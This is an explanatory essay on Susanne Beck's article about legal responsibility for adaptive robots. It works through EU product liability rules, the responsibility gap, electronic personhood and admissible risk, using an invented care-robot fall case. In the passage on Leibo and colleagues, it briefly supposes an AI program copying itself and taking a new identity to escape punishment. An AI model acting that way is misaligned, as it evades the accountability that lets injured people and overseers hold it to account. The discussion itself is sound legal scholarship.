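# Susanne Beck's "The problem of ascribing legal responsibility in the case of robotics"

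## The article and the liability problem it starts from

"The problem of ascribing legal responsibility in the case of robotics" is an article by the German criminal lawyer Susanne Beck. It appeared online in 2015 and in print in November 2016, in *AI & Society* (volume 31, number 4, pages 473 to 481). Beck writes about robots that keep adapting their behaviour during use. When such a robot injures someone, she argues, existing rules may leave the victim unable to show that any particular person is responsible, and therefore unable to get damages. She discusses several remedies, including a new legal status for machines called the "electronic person", and warns that they would also change how people understand personhood, dignity and responsibility. She therefore argues that society has to decide deliberately who should answer for a robot.

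The article belongs to Lindemann, Matsuzaki and Straub's *Special Issue on Going beyond the laboratory* (2016), a collection on the ethical, legal and social implications of autonomous robots. Beck spoke at a conference of the same name in Delmenhorst, northern Germany, in February 2014, about the legal status of robots and who is responsible for the damage they do. Care of the elderly is a recurring theme of the issue. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 31* (2016) lists a paper by Robert Sparrow on robots in aged care and another by Mark Coeckelbergh on care robots.

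Beck approaches the question of damages as a specialist in criminal law. Since 2013 she has been a professor at the University of Hanover, where her chair covers criminal law and procedure, comparative criminal law, and legal philosophy. She studied in Würzburg and at the London School of Economics and wrote her doctorate on stem cell research and criminal law, according to *Susanne Beck*, a biography page published by ZKM, the art and media centre in Karlsruhe.

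### What a victim has to prove

To win damages in court, a person must normally prove that she suffered damage, that the defendant caused it, and that he was at fault, meaning that he acted intentionally or carelessly. Lawyers call this fault-based liability. A patient whom a nurse drops can often prove all three. The hospital bill proves the damage, a witness saw the fall, and the usual rules for lifting patients show what the nurse should have done. If one of the three is missing, the claim fails and the patient bears the loss. She also loses if the court cannot tell what happened, because the burden of proof is on her.

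Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, gives the classical legal distinction between responsibility as an obligation to compensate for harm and responsibility as an obligation to submit to punishment. An employer or insurer can pay damages for someone else, but nobody can serve another person's sentence. In a criminal case over an accident, the charge is usually negligence, and the prosecutor has to show that a particular person failed to take the required care and could have foreseen the harm. German criminal law allows no punishment without guilt, so it has no counterpart to strict liability, the duty to pay for damage regardless of fault.

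Robots cause problems for this part of the law too. In lecture slides, Beck (2018) wrote that traditional concepts of attribution, foreseeability and guilt "have to be adjusted". However, the Horizons magazine article *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* reports that she has no problem with the idea that an accident with an autonomous machine might end with nobody punished. An injured person could accept that too and still want someone to pay her hospital bill.

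### Product liability under Directive 85/374

European lawmakers had stopped requiring proof of fault for defective goods thirty years before Beck's article. In *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), the Council of the European Communities called liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production. A producer owes compensation for damage caused by a defect in his product, however careful he was. Under Article 4, the injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. "Producer" includes makers of components, importers into the Community and firms that put their own brand on the goods. If nobody can identify the producer, the supplier takes his place. If several of them are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them.

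Article 9 defines damage as death, personal injury, and harm to property other than the defective product itself. The property must be of a kind that people ordinarily use privately, and the victim must have used it mainly that way. A threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that the euro later replaced at one to one) applies to property damage. National law still governs compensation for pain and suffering.

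A product is defective under Article 6 if it does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The court looks at all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use he could reasonably expect, and when he put it into circulation. The standard is the safety that the public at large may expect, not how well the product does its job. A product does not become defective merely because a better one comes out later.

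Article 7 contains six defences, and the producer has to prove whichever one he relies on. Some have little to do with robots, such as the defences that he never put the product into circulation or that the defect results from obeying mandatory regulations. Two are important for a machine that learns. Under Article 7(b), the producer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when he put the product into circulation, or arose later. Under Article 7(e), he is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude the Article 7(e) defence from their own law.

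Both defences depend on the product being finished when it leaves the factory. A kettle's faults either date from its manufacture or come from wear and misuse, and a court can usually tell which. The robots that worry Beck are designed to keep changing after the sale. She grants that robotics also has the familiar problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them is clearly responsible for it (elsewhere she speaks of the diffusion of responsibility). But she regards the capacity to learn and adapt as the crucial difference, because it means that someone has deliberately built in uncontrolled development, whereas the harm in a many-hands case is a side effect of cooperation.

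### A care robot lets a patient fall

An invented case shows how these rules work. A nursing home buys a robot that helps residents out of bed and into a wheelchair. Its software adjusts the timing of each transfer using data from earlier ones. The robot passed all its tests before delivery. Eight months later, it withdraws its supporting arm slightly sooner than it did at first, because most residents are steady on their feet by that point in the transfer and the software scores quick transfers more highly. One morning the arm moves away too early for an 81-year-old woman, who falls and breaks her hip. Treatment and rehabilitation cost 30,000 euros, and extra nursing costs 19,000. The fall also destroys her hearing aid, worth 1,000 euros. Her damage totals 50,000 euros, which she can prove with bills.

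She might first bring a claim against the user, meaning the nursing home and the nurse on duty, but she would have to show carelessness. She would have a good case if the nurse had skipped a check in the manual, or if the home had kept using the robot despite weeks of staff reports of near-falls. But suppose the nurse followed the manual, the home had the robot serviced on schedule and every earlier transfer ended safely. Nobody on the ward could have noticed that the timing had shifted by a fraction of a second. The woman then cannot prove fault, quite possibly because there was none. The home may also dispute causation by arguing that she slipped. To refute this, she needs the robot's movement records, which the producer may hold.

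Article 13 of the directive preserves the victim's rights under contract law and the general law of damages, and a claim based on the care contract may be easier to prove in some countries. So what Beck warns of can happen to a victim, but how often it does will vary with national law.

The woman's claim against the producer requires her to prove a defect rather than carelessness. This part of her case looks strong, because anyone is entitled to expect a lifting robot to hold on until the person can stand. The producer will invoke Article 7(b). He can argue that the dangerous timing developed later, on the ward, because test results from the day of delivery show the robot releasing people at the right moment.

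Her lawyers can reasonably argue that the design itself was defective, since a robot that can learn to let go too soon, with no fixed limit to prevent it, was unsafe from the start. Beck's point about built-in learning supports them, because a producer who sells adaptation as a feature can hardly treat its results as a later accident. If the court agrees, the producer loses unless the country has kept the defence in Article 7(e), which requires him to prove that nobody could have discovered the danger at the time. He will struggle to prove this if engineers already knew that systems of this kind can drift. He has a better chance if the fault arose from a combination of circumstances that no one had yet described.

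Under the directive, she could recover 49,500 euros, slightly less than her full damage. The 49,000 euros that follow from the injury count in full, but the 500-euro threshold halves the claim for the hearing aid to 500 euros. If either defence succeeds, she gets nothing on this basis. The directive also sets a time limit that suits learning machines badly. Under Article 11, her rights end ten years after the producer put that particular robot into circulation, unless she has already sued. If the robot had been in service for eleven years, she would be too late, even if it had developed the dangerous timing only the week before.

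The remaining possibility is the programmer. An employee who wrote the learning software is not a "producer" under the directive, so the woman must again prove carelessness, for example that he left out a safety limit that other engineers regard as standard. He will say that the method suited the task, that he implemented it correctly, and that the fatal timing came from data he never saw. If an outside company supplied the software, she could try to treat that company as a component maker. But Article 2 defines products as movable goods and electricity, so it is arguable whether software counts, and a component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the whole robot. The European Parliament (2024) named the unclear meaning of "product" and the difficulty of gathering evidence among the reasons for replacing the directive.

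A prosecutor would do no better with these facts, since he too would need an individual who ought to have foreseen the fall.

The woman's claims can fail for two reasons. Somebody may have been careless, but she cannot prove it. Access to the robot's records, or a rule shifting the burden of proof, would then help her. The other possibility is that everyone took proper care, in which case better evidence would only confirm that nobody is to blame.

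### The responsibility gap

Before Beck wrote, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) had already named the idea that nobody may be to blame. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To be in control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, it is clear who has control. The manufacturer passes it to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

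Learning machines disrupt this arrangement, and Matthias described how programmers gradually lose control. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network stores information in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so programmers can only test how it behaves. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces their control further because the system keeps experimenting after people have put it to use. Programmers then have to permit errors as part of the method. Even with a mathematical proof that the system will do well in the long run, they cannot tell what it will do at a given moment.

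Matthias defined the responsibility gap as cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them, so that the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility conflict with our sense of justice. In an example similar to the care robot, he imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its gait to save battery power, starts galloping, and runs into a small child. He asked whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or no one should be held responsible for the injury. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional concepts cannot bridge.

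Krook (2026) still uses the definition in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applying it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with limited human supervision. Neither the developer nor the user can predict what such an agent will do, even though the user gave the instructions.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, so his conclusion is too broad for the law of damages. Lack of control is a good reason not to punish someone, and it usually defeats a claim that depends on carelessness. It does not by itself defeat a claim under the directive, because a producer owes compensation for a defect whether or not he could control what the product did. The woman in the nursing home could still collect 49,500 euros even if nobody was to blame. Matthias noticed part of this, remarking that the legal interest of his cases varies with each country's product liability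 law, and that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers. A claim for damages therefore depends largely on the two defences in Article 7 and on what the victim can prove.

Matthias also wrote freely of machines that decide and learn. Beck uses the same words, but she calls "decision" and "learning" insufficient analogies with what human beings do, and she uses "autonomous" to mean only that a machine has a certain space for decision-making. She keeps the terms because there are no better ones yet. On this reading, the care robot's software calculated a release time from earlier transfers, and the result was wrong for the woman, but the robot made no judgement about whether she could stand.

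## The options for deciding who is liable

The fall in the nursing home cost 50,000 euros, which the patient must bear unless the law makes someone else pay. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Liability issues in the context of robotics, automation and ai*, written by lawyers at the University of Würzburg, lists who could be liable, including the manufacturer, the programmer, the person who put the machine to work, and possibly the machine itself. An insurer or a common fund could also pay.

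Beck considers how well existing rules on careless users and defective products apply to learning robots. The article's main example of a new remedy is the electronic person. The detailed proposals for strict user liability, compulsory insurance and compensation funds come mostly from other writers and from the European Parliament. In February 2017 Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission for legislation on the legal questions that robots might raise over the next 10 to 15 years, as Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported.

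| Option | Who pays | What the patient must prove | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, fault-based liability | Nursing home or nurse | Damage, causation, carelessness | Probably nothing |
| User, strict liability | Nursing home | Damage, causation | 50,000 euros |
| Producer, Directive 85/374 | Manufacturer | Damage, defect, causation | 49,500 euros, or nothing if a defence succeeds |
| Programmer | The employee or the employer | Damage, causation, carelessness | Probably nothing |
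| Compulsory liability insurance | Insurer of whoever is liable | The same as against the insured party | The same sum, with less risk of an empty pocket |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays in | Damage, and that a robot caused it | Up to the fund's limit |
| Electronic person | The robot's own assets or insurer | Damage and causation, if its liability is strict | Up to the assets or insured sum |

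### The user

The user is the easiest party for the patient to find, because she knows which home she lives in. The home also chose the robot, earns money with it and decides how closely the staff watch it. At present, though, the patient has to prove that the home or the nurse was careless.

Beck cites a judgment of the Munich local court of 19 July 2007 (case 275 C 15658/07) on how far a user may trust a technical aid. A customer had driven a hired car into a barrier that the parking aid failed to detect. The rental company claimed the excess, the part of the damage that the customer had agreed to bear. The court found for the company, holding that a driver may not rely on the technology and must check for himself.

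This was a small contractual dispute, and a local court's ruling does not bind other courts. But the court's reasoning applies to many automated aids. A person who could have looked cannot use the aid's failure as an excuse. Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars* gives a more serious example from criminal law, in which a parking system fails to detect a child because its sensors are dirty. A prudent driver would anticipate dirty sensors and children playing in car parks, so using the system does not by itself rule out a charge of negligence.

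Both drivers could have turned round and looked, but the nurse would have had to notice that the robot was withdrawing its arm a fraction of a second sooner than it used to. If a court applied the Munich reasoning to her, she would have to hold every patient herself during every transfer, which would leave the home little reason to have the robot. Beck warned in her lecture slides that transferring existing concepts to the "human in the loop", the person who supervises an automated system, will often be the wrong solution.

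A legislature could instead make the home strictly liable, as German law already does with people who keep pets. This would require a new statute, because German courts regard strict liability as an exception and have refused to extend it by analogy. Forster and Rieder (2021) conclude in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* that the rule for animals does not help someone injured by a robot.

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues against such a statute in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability*. He thinks liability for carelessness already gives users enough reason not to misuse a robot or tamper with it, as long as the manufacturer sells the hardware and software as one closed package. Strict liability would move the cost of accidents away from the manufacturer, who controls the safety features. The home could try to recover its 50,000 euros from the manufacturer,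 but that would take a second lawsuit, which Wagner considers wasteful. The patient might disagree, because she would already have her money, and the home is better placed than she is to argue about a defect, since it has service records and probably a lawyer.

### The producer and the programmer

Wagner would put the cost on the manufacturer. In his post for Oxford Law Blogs, he calls the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. The same algorithm runs in every robot of a series, while a careless driver affects only one car. If the manufacturer has to pay for the patient's hip, it has a reason to set a fixed lower limit on the release time in all its robots of that series.

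It is hard to decide whether a robot is defective under Directive 85/374. Lawyers often call liability under the directive strict, but Wagner disagrees. To decide whether a design is defective, a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm, much as it would in a negligence case. The court also needs something to compare the robot with. Suppose that nurses drop one patient in 10,000 transfers, this robot drops one in 50,000, and the best robot on the market drops one in 100,000. The robot is safe compared with nurses, but Wagner thinks this comparison is unsuitable, because algorithms outperform people in many ways and still have accidents that a person would have avoided. If the court compares it with the best robot instead, it is defective, and its maker pays for every fall, including those that the best robot would also have caused. Only the maker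 of the best algorithm would then avoid liability, and Wagner does not see how fair competition could survive that.

This is a problem for manufacturers, but less so for the patient. A robot that lets go of a person who cannot yet stand has failed at its basic task, and a court may not need accident statistics to reach that conclusion. The patient still has more to fear from the defence that the dangerous timing developed after delivery.

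The best argument for suing the programmer is that he chose the learning method and could have limited what the robot was able to learn. But even if the patient can prove him careless, 50,000 euros may be more than an employee can pay, so she would do better to sue his employer. Exposing individual programmers or researchers to such claims could also drive them away from useful work on care robots.

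Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament who drafted the 2017 resolution, suggested dividing responsibility by degrees. According to Out-Law News, she wanted the other parties' responsibility to fall as a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn rose, and the responsibility of its "teacher" to rise with the length of its "education". She added that skills gained through this education should not be confused with what a robot learns by itself. In the nursing home, it is hard to say who the teacher was, because the data came from ordinary transfers on the ward and nobody there meant to teach the robot anything. The proposal would also reward a manufacturer for selling a less predictable robot by reducing the manufacturer's share of the responsibility.

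### Insurance and compensation funds

In a report on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked whether to start from strict liability based on "who is best placed to insure". Delvaux suggested requiring producers to insure their robots. With compulsory insurance, a victim's compensation does not depend on the wealth of the person she sues, and the price of every robot includes a share of the cost of rare accidents.

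A liability insurer pays only when the insured party is liable. If the manufacturer has a good defence and the home took proper care, their insurers owe the patient nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore has to come with a rule that makes someone strictly liable, or with a fund that pays whether or not anyone is liable. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, pointed to the law on motor and aviation accidents as a model for separating insurance protection from the question of liability.

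Robohub's *Law abiding robots* objects that compulsory insurance and a compensation fund would push much of the responsibility onto insurers, who are already concerned about the correlated risks of autonomous cars. Accidents are correlated when they have a common cause. If a faulty update made the robots in 400 nursing homes let go too early, causing one fall like the patient's in each home, the claims would come to 20 million euros almost at once. A fund that had saved for occasional accidents could run out of money. Forster and Rieder also report the objection that a fund does not reliably protect the victim against insolvency.

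### The electronic person

The law treats a company as a person. It has a name, an entry in a register and its own assets, and its creditors can sue it. If it cannot pay, its shareholders normally lose only what they put in. Electronic personhood would extend this arrangement to robots. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* describes the status in the 2017 resolution as purely functional, a legal tool for registering, insuring and managing certain devices.

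A robot earns no wages, so other people would have to supply its assets. According to Horizons' account of Beck's views, one possibility is to compel manufacturers, owners and operators to deposit a sum that they forfeit if the robot causes damage. Forster and Rieder, citing a 2013 essay by Beck, mention compulsory insurance or a fund into which the producer and the operator pay. They also give an ancient precedent for the problem. After a flood in Ionian Asia Minor, landowners sued the river, which lost and had to pay a fine out of the ferry fares.

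If the care robot's maker, the nursing home and the maintenance company had deposited 200,000 euros between them in an account for the robot, the patient would sue the robot. She would still have to prove her damage and answer the home's suggestion that she simply slipped. But she would not have to find out whether the software, the sensors or the maintenance was to blame, or show that anyone was careless. She would receive 50,000 euros from the robot's account, and the three contributors could argue later about who should refill it.

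The robot's legal status would determine whose money the victim can claim, but the legislature would still have to decide when the robot owes it. A rule based on fault would be awkward because a robot cannot be careless in the way a nurse can. Liability would therefore probably have to be strict, and a legislature could just as well impose strict liability on the manufacturer or the home. The status adds a single defendant and a common account, which are more useful when several companies would otherwise blame one another than when one manufacturer plainly controls the product.

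Beck warns that giving robots legal personhood could affect ideas of personhood, dignity and responsibility outside the courtroom. A care robot that lifts patients, answers to a name and appears in court as a defendant is easier to mistake for a person than a company is, and companies have long been legal persons without causing that confusion. More practically, a manufacturer that has paid its deposit may come to regard accidents as the robot's responsibility.

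How serious this is depends partly on how the status is designed. Forster and Rieder reject full legal capacity for robots because it would raise the question of whether a robot may marry or inherit, and would conflict with the central place of human beings in the German constitution. They also reject giving robots only the capacity to make contracts, because German law grants that capacity only to those who can hold rights and duties. A special limited company for robots would be possible, but they consider it a roundabout solution that brings in the problems of company law. They prefer a third category beside natural and legal persons, with only the rights and duties that dealings with robots require. This narrower status addresses the worry about marriage and inheritance, but does not settle how people will think about a machine that the law calls a person.

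### The dispute over the 2017 resolution

The resolution only asked the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", at least for the most sophisticated ones, but it met strong opposition. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study written for Parliament's legal affairs committee, had already discussed the idea under the heading "Incongruity of establishing robots as liable legal persons". The Bar Council rejected legal personality for robots for at least the next 10 to 15 years because it thought existing European principles were sufficient.

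In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission, according to Horizons. They thought the proposal was premature and overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the analogy with corporations, because a legal person has human beings who represent and direct it and, they argued, a robot does not. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a statute could require every registered robot to have a human representative, and the manufacturer and the nursing home are already involved. The complaint about overestimated abilities is also irrelevant if the status is only a way of organising payment, since a company needs no abilities to own a bank account.

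Wagner accepts that legal status is a matter of function but rejects the electronic person. In his post for Oxford Law Blogs, he argues that the status would shield manufacturers and users from liability, as a company shields its shareholders, and so weaken their reasons to take care. If the care robot had only 30,000 euros and its maker were protected, the patient would lose 20,000. Proponents answer that the robot should have a fund or compulsory insurance, and Wagner agrees that insurance is more efficient. But manufacturers and users would still owe nothing above the insured sum. If lawmakers want such a limit, he thinks they should debate it openly rather than introduce it through a new kind of legal person. He concludes that electronic persons would shift accident costs onto users and away from the manufacturers who design the algorithms.

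This argument assumes that the status replaces the liability of the people behind the robot. A legislature could let the patient sue the robot first and the manufacturer for whatever remained unpaid. The manufacturer would then still have a reason to take care, but the companies would lose the limited liability that might have made the scheme attractive to them.

Wagner sees a use for electronic persons if users begin to assemble robots from separately bought hardware and software, or can alter the safety features themselves. Suppose the nursing home had bought an arm from one company and a control program from another, and its technician had changed the settings. The patient should not have to work out which of the three caused the fall. She could claim from the robot's insurer, which would then pursue the party at fault and bear the risk of failing to recover the money. According to Oxford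 Law Blogs, Wagner advises lawmakers to concentrate on product liability until such combinations become common.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and two colleagues at Google DeepMind defend legal personhood for a different case. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a machine could be sued without having a vote or being thought conscious. Their main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay the claim.

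For programs that do have an owner, they suggest a "digital peculium". The *peculium* was a fund that a Roman slave owner gave a slave to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to its value. An AI agent would similarly need registered capital or insurance. They concede that a program can escape punishment more easily than a ship, because it can copy itself and take a new identity. They therefore want registration, lasting identities and records of which program created which.

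These arguments do little for the patient in the nursing home, who can identify the manufacturer, the home and the robot. Leibo and colleagues argue that an owner may escape liability by saying he could not foresee what his machine would do, but strict liability would remove that excuse without making the machine a person. Their case for personhood is strongest where the owner cannot be found. It also fits with Beckers and Teubner's *Responsibility for algorithmic misconduct*, which argues for different liability rules for different types of machine behaviour and treats personification as the basis for only one of them.

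### What the European Union has chosen

The Commission left the idea of an electronic person out of the plans for AI it announced in April 2018, and promised guidance on product liability. The result was a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which the EU adopted in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The old directive continues to govern earlier products, so courts will use both for some years.

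Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately, and a company that develops it can be liable as a manufacturer. The rules don't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer who builds such software into a robot is still liable for defects in the robot.

Two changes concern products that keep learning after they are sold. First, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to go on learning. A recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the directive, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Second, the manufacturer can no longer use the defence that the defect arose later if the cause was software still under its control, and such causes can include a machine-learning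 algorithm or a missing safety update. The defence based on the state of scientific knowledge remains available, although member states may still restrict it.

The victim must still prove damage, defect and causation. Once she has made her claim plausible, however, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

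If the care robot had come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the patient could demand its movement records, and the manufacturer could no longer defend itself just by showing that the robot worked correctly on the day of delivery. She could also recover the full 50,000 euros, because the 500-euro threshold for property damage would no longer apply. If the robot was on the market before then, the old rules apply, and she would recover either 49,500 euros or nothing.

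The new directive also partly addresses Wagner's case of separate components. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes but do not have to create one. Someone harmed by an ownerless program built from free software could therefore still have nobody to sue.

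The Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. That could have helped the patient against both the nursing home and the manufacturer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. The patient's claim against the home still depends on national law.

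## Beck's case for a social choice about risk and blame

The new directive puts most of the cost of robot accidents on manufacturers. The European Union could have put it on users or on a common fund instead. Beck's article is about why anybody has to make such a choice. Set out in order, her reasoning has four steps:

1. People build robots with some room for decision and the ability to adapt during use.
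2. When such a robot causes harm, responsibility therefore no longer falls clearly on one person.
3. The facts about what caused the harm do not settle who should answer for it.
4. Society therefore has to choose who answers, and should do so deliberately.

The first step fits some robots better than others. The care robot in the nursing home kept adjusting its timing after delivery. Its maker could instead have let it learn in the laboratory and frozen its software before selling it. Such a robot might still surprise its maker, but tests done at delivery would remain a fair guide to its behaviour eight months later.

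The second step is stronger for punishment than for compensation, because a German prosecutor needs a particular person to charge. The patient can get her money without a single culprit, since the 1985 directive already lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of several liable producers.

A lack of proof alone doesn't justify the fourth step, since access to the robot's log could be enough to supply the proof. Suppose the log is complete and everyone has read it. The maker's learning method, the home's decision to buy the robot, the data from steadier residents and the patient's wish to get out of bed were all necessary for the fall, so all of them are causes. To pick one, a court still needs a rule that isn't in the log, for example that the party who could have prevented the fall most cheaply must pay.

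Responsibility for harm done by dogs and kettles was also partly a matter of choice, long before robots began to learn. The keeper of a pet, for example, pays for a bite because a legislature decided so. The existing rules usually make someone acceptable responsible, but with robots that learn, they risk leaving no one responsible. The patient then bears the loss, although no parliament may ever have considered her situation. This is a good reason to review the rules, but a weaker reason for one public decision, since courts could also adapt the rules case by case. Beck's best answer is her warning about personhood and dignity, because neither party to the patient's claim has much reason to ask how the court's solution will affect what people in general understand by a person.

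Society also has less freedom over punishment than over compensation. The German constitutional court bases the principle of no punishment without guilt on human dignity and holds that even a constitutional amendment could not abolish it, as Gless, Silverman and Weigend note in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). So a legislature could make the nursing home pay regardless of fault, but it could not imprison a blameless nurse.

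### Many hands and machines that learn

Beck cites the philosopher Hans Jonas on the problem of many hands, but treats learning as a different and more important problem. In an ordinary case of many hands, a patient hoist's strap might tear because the separate firms that wove, chose and inspected it were each a little careless. None of them wanted a weak strap, and an investigator with enough time could work out what each did wrong. The makers of the care robot, by contrast, intended its timing to change in ways they would not control, and they may have made no mistake.

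Beck's distinction makes it harder to find a mistake but easier to identify who took the risk. Someone who deliberately gives up control, and profits from doing so, is a better candidate to pay than a firm that supplied one strap. So the distinction supports producer liability at least as well as it supports the claim that responsibility has become unclear.

Beck returned to the subject in 2020 in a German article on criminal law, *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* ("The diffusion of criminal responsibility through digitalisation and learning systems"). She kept the distinction but looked more closely at the person who works with the machine. When a program prepares a decision, it excludes some options in advance, and its suggestions bias the person's choice among the rest. The contributions of program and person become so interwoven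 that it is hard to call the result the person's own work. This is distributed agency, in which people and machines produce an action together and none of them controls the whole.

Beck concluded that courts will be able to prove that a programmer, producer or user made a mistake only in exceptional cases. She based this on how learning systems work and gave no count of cases. Her conclusion may be too pessimistic for robots that record every movement, since those recordings can be better evidence than witnesses' conflicting memories.

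### Deciding which risks to accept

In the 2015 article, Beck wants society to decide whether robots should lift patients at all before anyone argues over who pays damages for the patient's hip. She complains that this question is rarely discussed, in public or among academics, and leaves it mainly to politics, ethics and the social sciences to answer.

She later compared robots with road traffic and nuclear power, which society considers useful enough to accept their dangers. If people decide to use artificial intelligence, she told Horizons, they "have to live with the possibility that something can go wrong". In criminal law, an admissible risk is a danger that society permits because the activity is useful, so someone who follows the rules is not to blame if harm results. Germany did not ban cars, for example, although Gless and colleagues report that 3,377 people died on its roads in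 2014, mostly because of human error.

The comparison is only about punishment. Beck also wants clear rules of civil liability, so a society could accept care robots, punish nobody for the fall, and still make sure the patient receives the full 50,000 euros.

Roads differ from nursing homes in that most people who bear the risks of traffic also use the roads. Beck's 2020 article partly addresses this difference. She argued that people who choose to take a risk themselves set their own limit, but that the limit must be lower where a system endangers people who have nothing to do with it. She also wanted to consider who benefits, how well the people involved can control the system, and whether they have used every available means of reducing the danger.

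The patient is somewhere in between. If she agreed to the robot after someone had explained what could go wrong, the home can argue that she accepted the risk. If the staff put her in it without her agreement, she is more like a pedestrian hit on the pavement by a self-driving car. Some residents cannot give valid consent. Beck listed this problem in her lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents and the Law* (2018), but did not resolve it there.

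Beck calls for a transparent public discussion of where the limits lie, but her 2020 article does not explain who should hold it or how it would end. Meanwhile, judges will have to decide cases. Manufacturers will also find it easier to take part than elderly people in nursing homes will.

### Foreseeability and technical standards

Beck's papers on criminal law explain what admissible risk would change. Learning robots complicate both parts of a negligence charge, foreseeability and the required care.

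Beck argued in 2020 that the more autonomous and dangerous a system is, the more certain it is to injure someone eventually, and the harder it is to predict how. The care robot's maker could expect that one of its thousands of robots would some day drop somebody, but could not have predicted this particular fall. If general foresight is enough, everyone who makes or uses such robots risks a conviction, which Beck fears would paralyse the whole field. But if the law requires foresight of the particular course of events, courts will hardly ever find anyone guilty. She did not settle where to draw the line, but wanted courts to consider how likely, serious and specific the danger was.

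German courts often look at technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to judge whether someone took the required care. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. Beck pointed out that there were still few standards for learning systems, and that some standards serve questionable interests or come from opaque procedures. A company's internal guidelines, for instance, mainly serve the company. In her view, criminal law should punish only breaches of rules that society as a whole accepts.

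Beck had been more accommodating toward standards four years earlier, in an essay quoted in Giannini's doctoral thesis, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. She argued that economic interests do not necessarily make a standard irrelevant to criminal law, because society relies on the bodies that write standards. An engineer whose colleagues all believe that following the standard is enough may also make an unavoidable mistake about the law, and so be free of guilt. The two views are compatible if a standard is of little help in judging whether a design was safe but of considerable help in judging whether an individual engineer deserves blame.

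In these earlier essays, Beck thought the law should rely less on foreseeability and outside standards than on admissible risk. People would have to "negotiate in each area of life" whether and on what conditions they accept robots. Someone who kept to those conditions would not be responsible for the consequences. Giannini concludes that Beck wants to restrict the use of criminal law in technological development.

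### The human in the loop

Beck is especially worried about the person nearest to the machine. In her 2018 slides, a radiologist chooses a wrong diagnosis from a program's suggestions, and the treatment harms the patient. The program had left out the correct diagnosis because its data on that condition were biased and mostly wrong. Without the program, the radiologist might have found the correct diagnosis herself, since it was part of her everyday work. Beck asks whether the law should make the human in the loop a "scapegoat".

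Her 2020 article shows why she would usually answer no. People use such systems because they themselves are too slow or know too little, and a duty to check everything would cancel the benefit. She cites an estimate that someone supervising a largely self-driving car needs between 6 and 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. Someone who keeps meaningful control remains responsible, but she proposed as a general rule that the harder it is, mentally or physically, for a person to go against the machine, the less the law should treat the result as that person's work.

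The nurse in the care home had only a fraction of a second to react, so under Beck's rule she would not be to blame. She might be to blame if she had seen the patient sway and had a stop button within reach. Beck suggested testing different forms of human-machine cooperation to find out when people are really in control. For the care robot, researchers could measure how often trained nurses notice an early release and how quickly they react.

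### The wish to punish someone

Beck's acceptance of accidents without punishment assumes that people can live with them. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* gives reasons to doubt this. When someone suffers harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as they take on more work, but they lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they won't have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this the retribution gap, and he thinks it is much harder to close than a gap in compensation, for which strict liability or insurance may be enough.

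Danaher's evidence is that all known societies punish, that people in experiments punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and that they punish mostly according to what the offender deserves. This shows that people want the guilty punished, but it is less clear that they still want a culprit once they believe there was none. Danaher links the two by citing a human tendency to see an agent behind events. But the patient's daughter may be furious with the home for weeks and still accept a report that everyone took care.

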